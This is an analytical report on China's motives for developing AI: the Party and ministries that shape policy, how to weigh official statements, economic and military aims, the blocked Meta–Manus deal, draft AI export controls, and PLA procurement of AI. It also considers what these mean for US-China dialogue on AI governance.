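# China's motives for developing AI and the prospects for US-China cooperation on AI governance

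## Who decides China's AI policy, and how can outsiders tell what they want?

The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) decides China's policy on artificial intelligence (AI), and government ministries work out and apply the details. China is the main competitor of the United States in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and in May 2026 the two governments announced that they would open a dialogue on AI. How much that dialogue can achieve depends a good deal on what China's leaders want AI for. They rarely explain their reasons at length in public, so outsiders have to infer them from speeches, plans, rules, budgets and conduct.

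### The Party above the state

China's government is headed by a cabinet, the State Council, which is subordinate to the Communist Party. The Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, leads the Politburo and its seven-member Standing Committee. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, a guide to the leadership, listed among the Politburo's members the Party's chiefs of propaganda, personnel and law enforcement, several vice premiers, two generals, the top diplomat and a number of provincial Party secretaries. Disputes between officials who want growth and officials who want order can therefore end up before the same body, which Xi chairs. *The reshaping of the Chinese party-state under Xi Jinping's rule* (Kou, 2024) describes how he has been drawing power towards the Party's centre since 2012.

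The Party controls the ministries through commissions, which are committees of senior leaders that each oversee a single field, and through Party committees inside each ministry. Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes this structure in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* The top leaders give direction and approval. The State Council issues the big development plans and mainly wants the technology to be used. Its most recent plan, AI Plus (2025), aims to spread AI through industry, services, science and administration. Agencies one level down write almost all the binding rules, and they do not all want the same thing.

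The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the chief regulator. It began by policing online content, and its first concern with AI has been to keep chatbots and recommendation algorithms from undoing the Party's existing controls on what people read. Companies must register their models with it and test them before release. In the past two years or so, the CAC and the technical bodies under it have also taken up cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The CAC is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator. Xi chaired that commission before passing it to Cai Qi, his chief of staff. According to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping’s chief of staff is China’s new internet tsar, sources say*, Xi had not handed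 over any such post before, and Cai still answers to him.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, mostly pushes in the opposite direction. It wants AI used across the economy, and it has a large say over funding and compute, the computing power (chiefly advanced chips) needed to train and run models. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across departments. Nobody announced this, and Sheehan says he cannot confirm how the arrangement works. One sign of it is that the NDRC signed second, after the CAC, when seven agencies issued rules on generative AI in July 2023. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy since 2017 describes the order of signatures as one measure of a ministry's influence.

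Three other ministries have narrower interests. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leaders on where AI is heading and how to replace the "chokepoint" technologies that China depends on foreigners for. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants factories and firms to adopt AI, and it sets many of the technical standards. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants China to take part wherever governments write rules, preferably at the United Nations. Its diplomats there have backed a central role for the UN, promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization and voiced concern about autonomous weapons, arms races and terrorist misuse, as Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* records.

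Outsiders can see less of the security services. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and secret police service, helps test AI for its effect on software vulnerabilities, and its minister, Chen Yixin, has published an essay on the dangers of AI. Such an agency will tend to look first for spies, leaks and subversion. The armed forces answer to the Party's military commission, not the cabinet, and are interested in what AI can do in war. The Chinese participants Sheehan suggests for a dialogue with Washington include no one from the military, so a deal that touched on weapons would need people from outside that group.

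He also notes that officials who are good at talking to Americans often have little power at home, while powerful officials often lack the experience or the desire to talk to foreigners. A diplomat's conciliatory stance is therefore weak evidence of what the CAC or the MSS would accept.

### Four motives

Most of what Chinese leaders say and do about AI fits four motives. They want it to drive growth under the Party's direction. They want an advantage over rivals, above all the United States, whose export controls (bans or licence requirements on sending certain goods or technologies abroad) restrict the chips Chinese companies can buy. They want to protect Party rule, which falls under the official term "political security", along with the political system and its ideology. And they want to avoid losing control of AI itself. Xi touched on several of these motives in April 2025 at a Politburo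 study session, where the leaders hear an expert and Xi then sets out the official line. According to the state news agency Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he urged the country to upgrade its industries, master high-end chips and "win superiority", and also to build warning and emergency systems against "unprecedented risks and challenges".

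China's leaders seem to shift the balance between these aims depending on how well they think China is doing. The Carnegie Endowment history argues that they tighten control when they think China has caught up and relax it when they feel behind. In December 2026, China is further behind than it was at the start of the year. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that three American companies hold all of the top ten places on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, is 18 points below the leader, compared with 4 in January. Some of that change probably comes from a revision of the index, which now gives more weight to complex, many-step tasks. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

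### How much weight a statement carries

Chinese institutions publish a great deal about AI, and much of it is not policy. The sources, roughly from most to least authoritative, are Xi's speeches, plans of the Party leadership and the State Council, binding rules, ministers' essays, articles in the Party journal *Qiushi*, and the views of scholars and companies.

Xi's words come first because every official below him has to act on them. Study sessions take place about every six weeks, but by April 2025 only two had dealt with AI, the first in October 2018. ChinaTalk notes that outsiders see only a summary of Xi's closing remarks and none of the discussion. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), an English version of the 2018 summary, quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who says the sessions serve to signal to lower officials and build consensus among the leaders, but also to improve the leaders' image.

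Plans rank next, and they vary in how specific they are. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a gathering of senior Party leaders that sets economic and social policy about every five years, adopted a decision with some 300 reforms to complete by 2029. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* calls the decision aspirational. AI Plus was even vaguer at first. The Carnegie Endowment history describes it as a "policy meme", a rallying cry that didn't divide duties between ministries. The State Council then turned it into a formal policy running to 2035, and the NDRC took charge of implementing it.

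From that point AI Plus was much better evidence of what the leadership wanted, since a plan with a lead agency and money behind it changes what thousands of officials do. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, made a similar observation about 2017, when AI joined the government's list of science "megaprojects": the label mattered because substantial funding came with it. A minister who signs an essay spends nothing and commits no other ministry. He may be voicing agreed policy, or he may be arguing his own ministry's side in a dispute he has yet to win, and from outside the two look alike. Chen's essay and *Qiushi*'s warnings about loss of control both call for this caution. (*Qiushi* prints Xi's speeches too, and those carry Xi's authority.)

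Binding rules have less authority than the grand plans, but they can be more informative because they show what the state will make companies do. Enforcement is patchy, however. The CAC issued rules in November 2022 that required watermarks on AI-generated video, and nearly two years later the China Media Project (2024), a research group that studies Chinese media, found large video companies removing the marks as a perk for paying subscribers. Some documents resemble rules but aren't binding. A standards committee under the CAC published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 that the same researchers called closer to a "wishlist". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read its successor as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. This is good evidence of what the government's technical advisers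 think, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

Scholars and companies have the least say in policy, but they sometimes express ideas before the leaders do. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry wrote that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, treats this as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the leaders' views. In 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that used almost the same phrase. Academics sit on the government's advisory bodies, so their ideas do reach the leaders, though it is hard to predict which ones will.

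### The two meanings of *anquan*

Even a statement of the highest rank can be hard to interpret, because Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a paper from Wuhan University, borrows a simple distinction in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English speakers could see the change of emphasis, but the two names are the same in ordinary Chinese. Zhao wants engineers to adopt a separate word for security, so the confusion troubles Chinese specialists as well as translators. It is also widespread. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a network analysis of policy documents, found that *anquan* was the most central term in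 the Chinese ones, ahead of "artificial intelligence".

The Third Plenum decision includes the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度, in which *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security". In the official English translation, the Party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg (2024) reported the same clause as a promise to "set up AI security supervision system". A foreigner who reads only the official version may well conclude that Beijing fears accidents and runaway machines, much as Western safety researchers do, and might welcome joint work on testing. Bloomberg's wording suggests a fear of hackers, stolen secrets and perhaps subversive chatbots, and a government with those fears would want to keep outsiders well away from its systems. Both translations are defensible. The official translators used both senses in the same sentence, which opens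 with a pledge to strengthen the "cybersecurity system", where "security" also translates *anquan*.

Sheehan points out that the clause appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards, while the decision deals with generative AI and online opinion elsewhere. He infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, which seems the best reading. It is less clear whether they meant loss of control. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. A follow-up article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, came closer to this concern by calling for research into "frontier safety technology".

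The same problem can make leaders seem to have changed their minds when they haven't. At study sessions in 2018 and 2025, Xi described the AI he wanted with a stock phrase that leaders have used for years. DigiChina's translation of the 2018 session renders it as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while the English text of the 2025 session has "safety, reliability, and controllability", so a reader comparing the two might think Xi had moved from security to safety. Sheehan thinks earlier uses of the phrase had more to do with national security and sovereign control than with technical safety. "Controllable" is ambiguous too, since in the 2025 speech Xi also applied it to chips and software, where it means independence from foreign suppliers.

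### Words, money and costly choices

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence of motive, but speakers can tailor them to an audience. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI in Britain in November 2023. As Sheehan observes, Chinese officials had reason to sign whether or not they shared the concern, because the text placed no new requirements on anyone and they had long worried about exclusion from international rule-making. China had a similar incentive to create the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts had told China that it needed such an institute even to be considered for a new international network. It remains unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its member organisations. The same caution applies to readouts,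 the summaries that a government publishes of its meetings with another government, and to state media aimed at foreigners. In October 2026, for example, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

Outsiders can check public statements against what officials and companies say in Chinese to the people who have to act on it. In December 2024, China's main AI developers signed a pledge, in both languages, on what the English text called "AI safety and security". Some Western researchers took it as a sign of shared concern about catastrophic risk. The China Media Project compared the pledge with the CAC's testing standards, which ten of the seventeen signatories had helped to prepare. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". The companies may also sincerely worry about catastrophe, but outsiders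 cannot tell from the pledge alone.

Spending is harder to fake than public statements, but the people who control it have aims of their own. In 2025 local governments and state-owned companies rushed to adopt the open-weight models of the Chinese company DeepSeek (models whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and alter them). Many did so despite heavy debts, and the Carnegie Endowment history attributes this partly to provincial officials who wanted to attract investment and look competent. The 2017 national plan had set off a similar rush, and it worked largely by redirecting existing state venture funds. Adding up such budgets would overstate how much of the enthusiasm came from Beijing. Budgets are also a poor guide to the relative strength of motives, because chips and data centres cost far more than safety research. A government could worry a good deal about losing control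 of AI and still spend little on preventing it.

Outsiders can learn more from choices in which the leaders give up one thing they want for another. From 2020 to 2022 the Party reined in its technology companies, with penalties that included a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba. This is some evidence that the Party puts control above growth, though the sacrifice may have looked small at the time, because the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021 and many in the Party believed that Chinese AI had largely caught up. A sacrifice can also serve several motives at once. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports because they know things that might count as state secrets. This keeps knowledge from American rivals and tightens the Party's grip on a private company, and an outsider who knows only about the passports cannot tell which purpose came first.

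## What does Beijing want from AI economically, and how does it keep hold of the companies?

China's leaders want AI to raise productivity because older sources of growth are weakening. Rogier Creemers, who teaches Chinese law and governance at Leiden University, explained in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that low-value export manufacturing no longer drove the economy as it once had, and that AI could raise output per worker and create new products to sell. When the government issued its first national AI plan in 2017, the economy was growing by about 6.5 percent a year. By 2022 growth had fallen to 3.1 percent, and the Carnegie Endowment history describes a property slump and local governments so deep in debt that many could not pay salaries. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.5 percent, even with a boom in technology exports, according to China Briefing's *China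 Technology Export Controls* (2026).

China's workforce is shrinking too. The working-age population had been falling for years when the total population began to fall in 2022, and in 2025 the government began raising the retirement age for the first time since the 1950s. With fewer workers, output grows only if each worker produces more. Still, ageing seems to be more of a background condition than a stated reason for developing AI. In the AI Plus passage of the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which Qiushi's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) quotes at length, Beijing promises a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and does not mention ageing.

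### Targets, money and results

In its 2017 plan, the State Council aimed for China to match the world's leaders in AI by 2020, lead in some fields by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $140 billion) by 2030. Officials at the time mostly thought of AI as separate applications, such as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. The Carnegie Endowment history notes that they could not yet foresee what generative models would do.

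The 2025 AI Plus policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants "new-generation" smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The five-year plan approved by the legislature in March 2026 made deepening AI Plus part of national economic policy, along with building a nationwide computing network somewhat ahead of demand.

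China easily passed the 2017 plan's targets for the size of its AI industry. The industry ministry put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the target for that year and already above the target for 2030. But officials decide which companies count as "core", and much of the growth came from a kind of AI that the planners had not foreseen. Progress on the plan's goals for quality is harder to measure. Chinese companies came to lead in face recognition, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) credits China with about 60 percent of the world's AI patents, though the number of patents is a poor measure of their worth. China's best models are still well behind the American ones, so the quality goal for 2030 looks distant.

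The AI Plus targets are so loosely defined that they may be impossible to miss. The State Council did not say what counts as a new-generation device or agent, or whether the 70 percent refers to people, companies or machines. China's official internet statistics agency counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, about 43 percent of the population, but that figure covers anyone who has tried a chatbot.

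Investment has been much less steady than the plans. Chinese start-ups took 11 percent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2016 and 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the 38 percent that went to American ones. The state helped make this growth possible by setting up an average of 238 venture funds a year, at all levels of government, between 2013 and 2018. These funds reached inland regions that private investors avoided. Private investment later fell, and in 2024 it was $9 billion in China and $109 billion in the United States, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Beijing has tried to fill part of the gap, with a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025 and, two months later, plans for a broader technology fund meant to draw in a trillion yuan over 20 years. Private investors may now be returning. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for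 overseas use* (Stan, 2026), DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in a single round in October 2026 from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which would be more than the whole Chinese industry got from private investors in 2024.

### Is wide use the goal, or a second best?

The AI Plus targets are based on the number of users rather than on capabilities, which fits a common reading of Chinese policy that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about building the most powerful model. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University, argued for this strategy in a journal from the publisher of *Qiushi*. He warned against "large-model worship", idle computing capacity and duplicated projects, and wanted policy to favour small, specialised models that do more useful work per unit of computing power. China's strengths, in his account,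 are plentiful electricity, a complete range of industries and millions of manufacturers with problems for AI to solve. Each factory that uses AI also produces data and engineering experience that improve the next version.

Yang is a professor, not a policymaker, and his essay also contains much of the evidence for the opposing view. He wants the state to concentrate resources on large models, advanced chips and training software, and he regrets that China has been better at improving other people's inventions than at making its own. He also admits that China still depends on foreign suppliers for high-end training chips. A country short of chips because of American controls has good reason to praise small models, even if it would build large ones with more chips. Beijing's draft export rules of October 2026 include special provisions for models in the global top ten, which also suggests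 that officials consider such models important.

Beijing's plans put wide use of AI first, but nobody outside can tell how much of that is preference and how much is due to a shortage of chips. If Beijing is content with wide use, it would give up little by agreeing to limit the most powerful models, but if it is only waiting for chips, it would be giving up something it wants and would probably ask for a lot in return.

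### The state's hold on companies

Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies, and the state has several ways to influence them without owning them, the most common being money. State funds take stakes in them, and cities compete to subsidise computing power. Shanghai, for example, announced 600 million yuan in computing vouchers for companies in 2025. A start-up that depends on such help has a reason to work on what officials favour.

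Special shares, often called golden shares, give the state influence for very little money. A state investor buys a small stake, typically 1 percent, in an important subsidiary and gets a seat on its board. In 2021 a state-backed company did this at the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's largest AI developers. Such board seats were one of the tools the state used in its 2020–2022 campaign against technology companies.

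The Party is also present inside companies. Its constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with three or more Party members, and company law obliges firms to provide the conditions for its activities. Outsiders can see from these rules that a channel exists, but not how often anyone uses it to change a decision about a model. A private developer with a Party committee may get detailed instructions or may mainly host study meetings.

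The state can also control where companies list their shares and where their staff travel. Chinese founders have traditionally listed an offshore holding company, an arrangement known as a red-chip structure. According to the law firm Withers, the securities regulator now pushes companies to list in Hong Kong through H-shares, which are shares in the mainland company itself, so the listed firm stays fully under Chinese law. In the best-known example of travel controls, some DeepSeek employees reportedly gave up their passports.

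Officials help companies as well as restrict them. In August 2026 the CAC, better known for censorship, issued an action plan for 2026–2030 to help digital and AI companies compete abroad. The Trivium China Podcast, which follows Chinese policy, noted that the plan also contained pointed language about how those companies should behave overseas. Beijing wants its companies to sell to the world but is much less willing to let foreigners buy them.

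### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and does other office tasks. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan and launched the product in March 2025. Two months later the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the move let it get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta in a deal worth about $2 billion.

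Beijing intervened in the acquisition of Manus, although on paper the deal had little to do with China. The buyer was a Delaware corporation and the company that appeared on the selling side was Singaporean, according to an analysis published by Chambers, a guide to law firms. The commerce ministry announced a review on January 8, 2026. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that the ministry meant to apply the rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment. The authorities also reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China.

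The decision was made under a different set of rules, those for reviewing foreign investment for security risks. On April 27 the office in the NDRC that conducts these reviews prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* reports that the announcement was one line long and did not name Meta. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector since the review rules took effect in 2021.

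Meta complied, though this could not undo whatever its engineers had learned in the months since the deal. In August Manus told its users that it would delete data some of them had generated since the day of the acquisition, and by early September the founders were running the company independently again. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported that Manus's ownership was unresolved and that Tencent was under discussion as the largest shareholder.

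The case is strong evidence that Beijing will give up foreign money to keep AI talent and technology in Chinese hands. The government acted after the sale, against a company that had already left China, and did so weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) expected the ruling to discourage founders and investors across China's AI sector, who now had to doubt whether they could ever sell to an American buyer. The case is weaker evidence of Beijing's motives. The officials gave no reasons, and a wish to build national champions, to avoid helping the United States or to discipline founders who leave would each have led to the same order. If foreign sales and offshore listings both become harder, though, Chinese AI companies will depend more on Chinese investors, over whom the state has far more influence.

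### Open-weight models and the draft export controls

Although Beijing is trying to keep technology at home, it lets companies publish their best models for anyone to download. This benefits a country that is behind. A developer whose model is not the best in the world gives up less revenue by releasing it, and gains users who would otherwise have chosen an American product. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese models have become more widely used abroad since early 2025 through low prices and improving quality. Free models also support AI Plus, because a small factory or a county government can run one without paying a licence fee. Open release is useful in diplomacy too. In his keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi urged countries to encourage open source and sharing, which sets China apart from American companies that keep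 their strongest models closed.

The drawback is that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. Officials began to reconsider as Chinese models became more capable. The newsletter Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June 2026 between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

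The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on October 16 was much milder. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The AI items fall under models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the draft treats them in four ways.

| Treatment | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | AI that generates and mutates malicious code; large models trained on "core data"; agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
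| Licence required | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities; models trained on "important data"; agents above a set level of performance; design of stacked AI chips |
| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources; work on international standards |
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source releases or papers; foreign use of a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection between programs); light versions that run on a user's device |

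"Core data" and "important data" are categories in Chinese law for information whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. Large models also face thresholds: more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. The capability threshold may not cover any Chinese model for now, unless officials use a ranking that places Chinese models higher than the Artificial Analysis index does.

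The controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. According to the commerce ministry's explanation in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a foreign customer who sends questions to a model in China receives only answers, so no licence is needed. If the developer installs the same restricted model on the customer's computers abroad, the technology has left China, so the controls apply. Installing it on the developer's own cloud servers abroad can qualify for an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

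This scheme treats open-weight releases leniently. Models that are already public stay outside the controls, but a new one that meets the criteria would now need a licence, even if the ministry promises to grant it almost as soon as the company applies. Officials would therefore learn of the release in advance, and they could later make the licence harder to get without writing a new law. It is also unclear when officials would restrict the export of a general-purpose model that can both find vulnerabilities and write malicious code, and when they would prohibit it.

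The ministry consulted major firms before publishing the draft catalogue, according to its question-and-answer text, CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The text also says that exporters of the listed technologies must register before exporting until the final catalogue takes effect. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Public consultation on the draft closed on November 15.

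The ministry's first stated reason was to keep AI under human control and away from "non-state actors" who might attack critical systems. The ban on malicious-code technology fits that reason well, but the chip designs, solar-panel techniques and gene-therapy techniques in the same package fit it less well. Cui Fan, a trade scholar, spoke more plainly in a Global Times interview of protecting China's economic and technological interests and stopping foreigners from "cherry-picking" its best technology. The draft looks like an economic measure with a real security component. The best evidence is its exemptions, which protect almost every way Chinese companies make money from AI abroad.

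### Jobs

Higher productivity helps the Party only if workers displaced by AI find other jobs. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. An ageing population will not solve the problem by itself, because many retiring workers are leaving factories, farms and building sites, while generative AI is best at the desk work that new graduates hope to do.

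Officials acknowledge that AI could displace workers. The AI Plus document calls for assessing the risks AI applications pose to jobs and for steering innovation towards fields that create them. In October 2025, the Party leadership proposed that the 2026–2030 plan include monitoring and early warning of new technology's effects on employment, and in January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy document on AI and jobs. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published a model case in which arbitrators ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over his tasks.

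The June 2026 essays in Qiushi differ in tone on whether machines will replace people. Yang treats the panic about this as a misunderstanding of the technology, while another contributor, Wang Xiaowei, writes that some occupations may disappear and that basic mental work may lose value. Both are academics, but an official journal would be unlikely to print Wang's view if the subject were closed to debate.

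So far these concerns have tempered Beijing's pursuit of growth without overriding it. The government has promised to watch for job losses and has made some dismissals harder, which puts part of the cost on employers. But it has kept the AI Plus adoption targets for 2027 and 2030.

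## What advantage over rivals does Beijing seek from AI?

China's leaders also want AI to make the country stronger than its rivals, above all in war. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has not fought a war for decades. It measures itself against the United States, which it calls the "strong enemy" in its writings. Its strategic guidelines are secret, so outsiders rely on PLA textbooks and journals, notices inviting bids for military work, and American assessments such as the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), an annual report to Congress that mostly covers 2024.

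### What "intelligentized" warfare means

PLA writers divide military modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation provides modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, "informatization" connects these through networks and data, and "intelligentization" adds AI. The stages overlap, and the official goal for 2027 is to speed up all three together. The Department of Defense describes intelligentized warfare as the full integration of AI, big data and advanced computing into the armed forces. In 2024 the PLA was still developing the theory and testing different systems.

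PLA doctrine treats an army as a system of sensors, communication links, command posts and weapons, best beaten by breaking the parts the rest depend on. Since 2021, PLA writings have described "multi-domain precision warfare" as the core operational concept. Networks would gather data from space, air, sea, land and cyberspace, AI would pick out weak points in the enemy's system, and a central command would send whichever forces could best attack them. In a war over Taiwan, that might mean finding an American aircraft carrier, working out which satellites and links it relies on, and jamming or destroying those first. The PLA thinks it needs AI for this because human staff could not read that much data in time.

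### What the PLA is trying to buy

The most detailed evidence of what the PLA wants comes from its requests to suppliers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 public requests related to AI from 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests from a larger set using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a model, and read a large share themselves. They did not count the requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so their findings show the range of what the PLA wants but not how much of each thing it wants.

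Many of the requests concern command decisions. The PLA asked for systems to predict unrest and political tension abroad from news, social media and business data, and for systems to help officers choose targets. One system was to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also wanted better ways to detect American ships and submarines and counter American satellites. It sought surveillance software that recognises people by their faces or their walk, and tools that recover deleted data.

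Other requests were for making and detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Chinese military researchers have complained that the PLA lacks people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing propaganda for foreigners. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon believes generative AI could make up for this shortage.

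The public requests included no major weapons, so the evidence on drones comes mostly from elsewhere. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a military parade in September 2025 at which the PLA showed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. Governments choose what to display at parades, and the aircraft may be far from ready.

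On cyber operations, the newest evidence is a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees cite procurement records in which the PLA sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models for a command system. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a news summary of the report, the military uses such models in cyber training exercises, which include "intelligent attack", and has also wanted AI for writing medical records. The committees were arguing for limits on Chinese models in the United States, so they had a reason to stress the military link. Chinese researchers use American models as well: Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*,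 reported that they had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. (China's own security services worry about the hacking abilities of American models.)

Most of the requests in the CSET study had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Such projects are more likely to produce prototypes than systems troops depend on. Probasco and colleagues see the requests as a sign of fast experimentation, which may matter more in the long run than any single product.

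### How civilian firms and universities supply the armed forces

Under a policy called military-civil fusion, Beijing tries to give the PLA access to civilian technology and to expose China's inefficient state arms companies to some competition. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. Officials now use the phrase less in public, but their aims seem unchanged.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined who wins the PLA's AI-related contracts, using 2,857 public notices of contracts awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They used language models to extract names and prices from the notices, and checked a sample by hand. The notices listed 1,560 winners. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations where they could, then studied the 338 organisations with at least two contracts.

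Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were what the study calls nontraditional vendors, companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the universities and research institutes. State-owned companies still received most of the money, with $242.9 million compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for universities and research institutes. Their contracts averaged about $747,000, more than four times the average for either of the other groups.

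Among the biggest suppliers, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. Seven universities with close military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, won 114 between them. iFlytek Digital led the nontraditional vendors with 20, including one for speech processing and translation. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that played a key part in state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet, until it was sold to a group that benefited iFlytek executives, among others. A company can therefore count as nontraditional in the study and still have close ties to the state.

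The PLA seems to be buying more. It published 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent (the study gives 16 percent). But the 2,090 contracts with a published price came to only $535.5 million over two years, a small sum next to China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The data also exclude classified contracts, which may well include the most important systems.

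The contracts are good evidence that the PLA wants AI from a wide range of civilian suppliers, but much weaker evidence of how much it spends or how well the products work. They also suggest that outside pressure will be hard to apply to all these suppliers, most of which are not under US sanctions. CSET's *China is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes McFaul as saying that the variety of technologies "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain" the PLA's modernisation. An agreement to limit military AI would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors could not easily tell a translation system for an intelligence unit from one for a travel company.

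### American assessments and Chinese doubts

The Department of Defense judged that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones in 2024. It expects such models to be useful for writing code in cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda, but it does not estimate how far China's military has progressed with any of these uses. It also concluded that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, told the Senate in March 2026 that China was developing the ability to take Taiwan by force but would probably seek to set the conditions for unification without a war (ODNI 2026). This is compatible with the Department's conclusion, which concerns China's expected military capability rather than its likely course of action.

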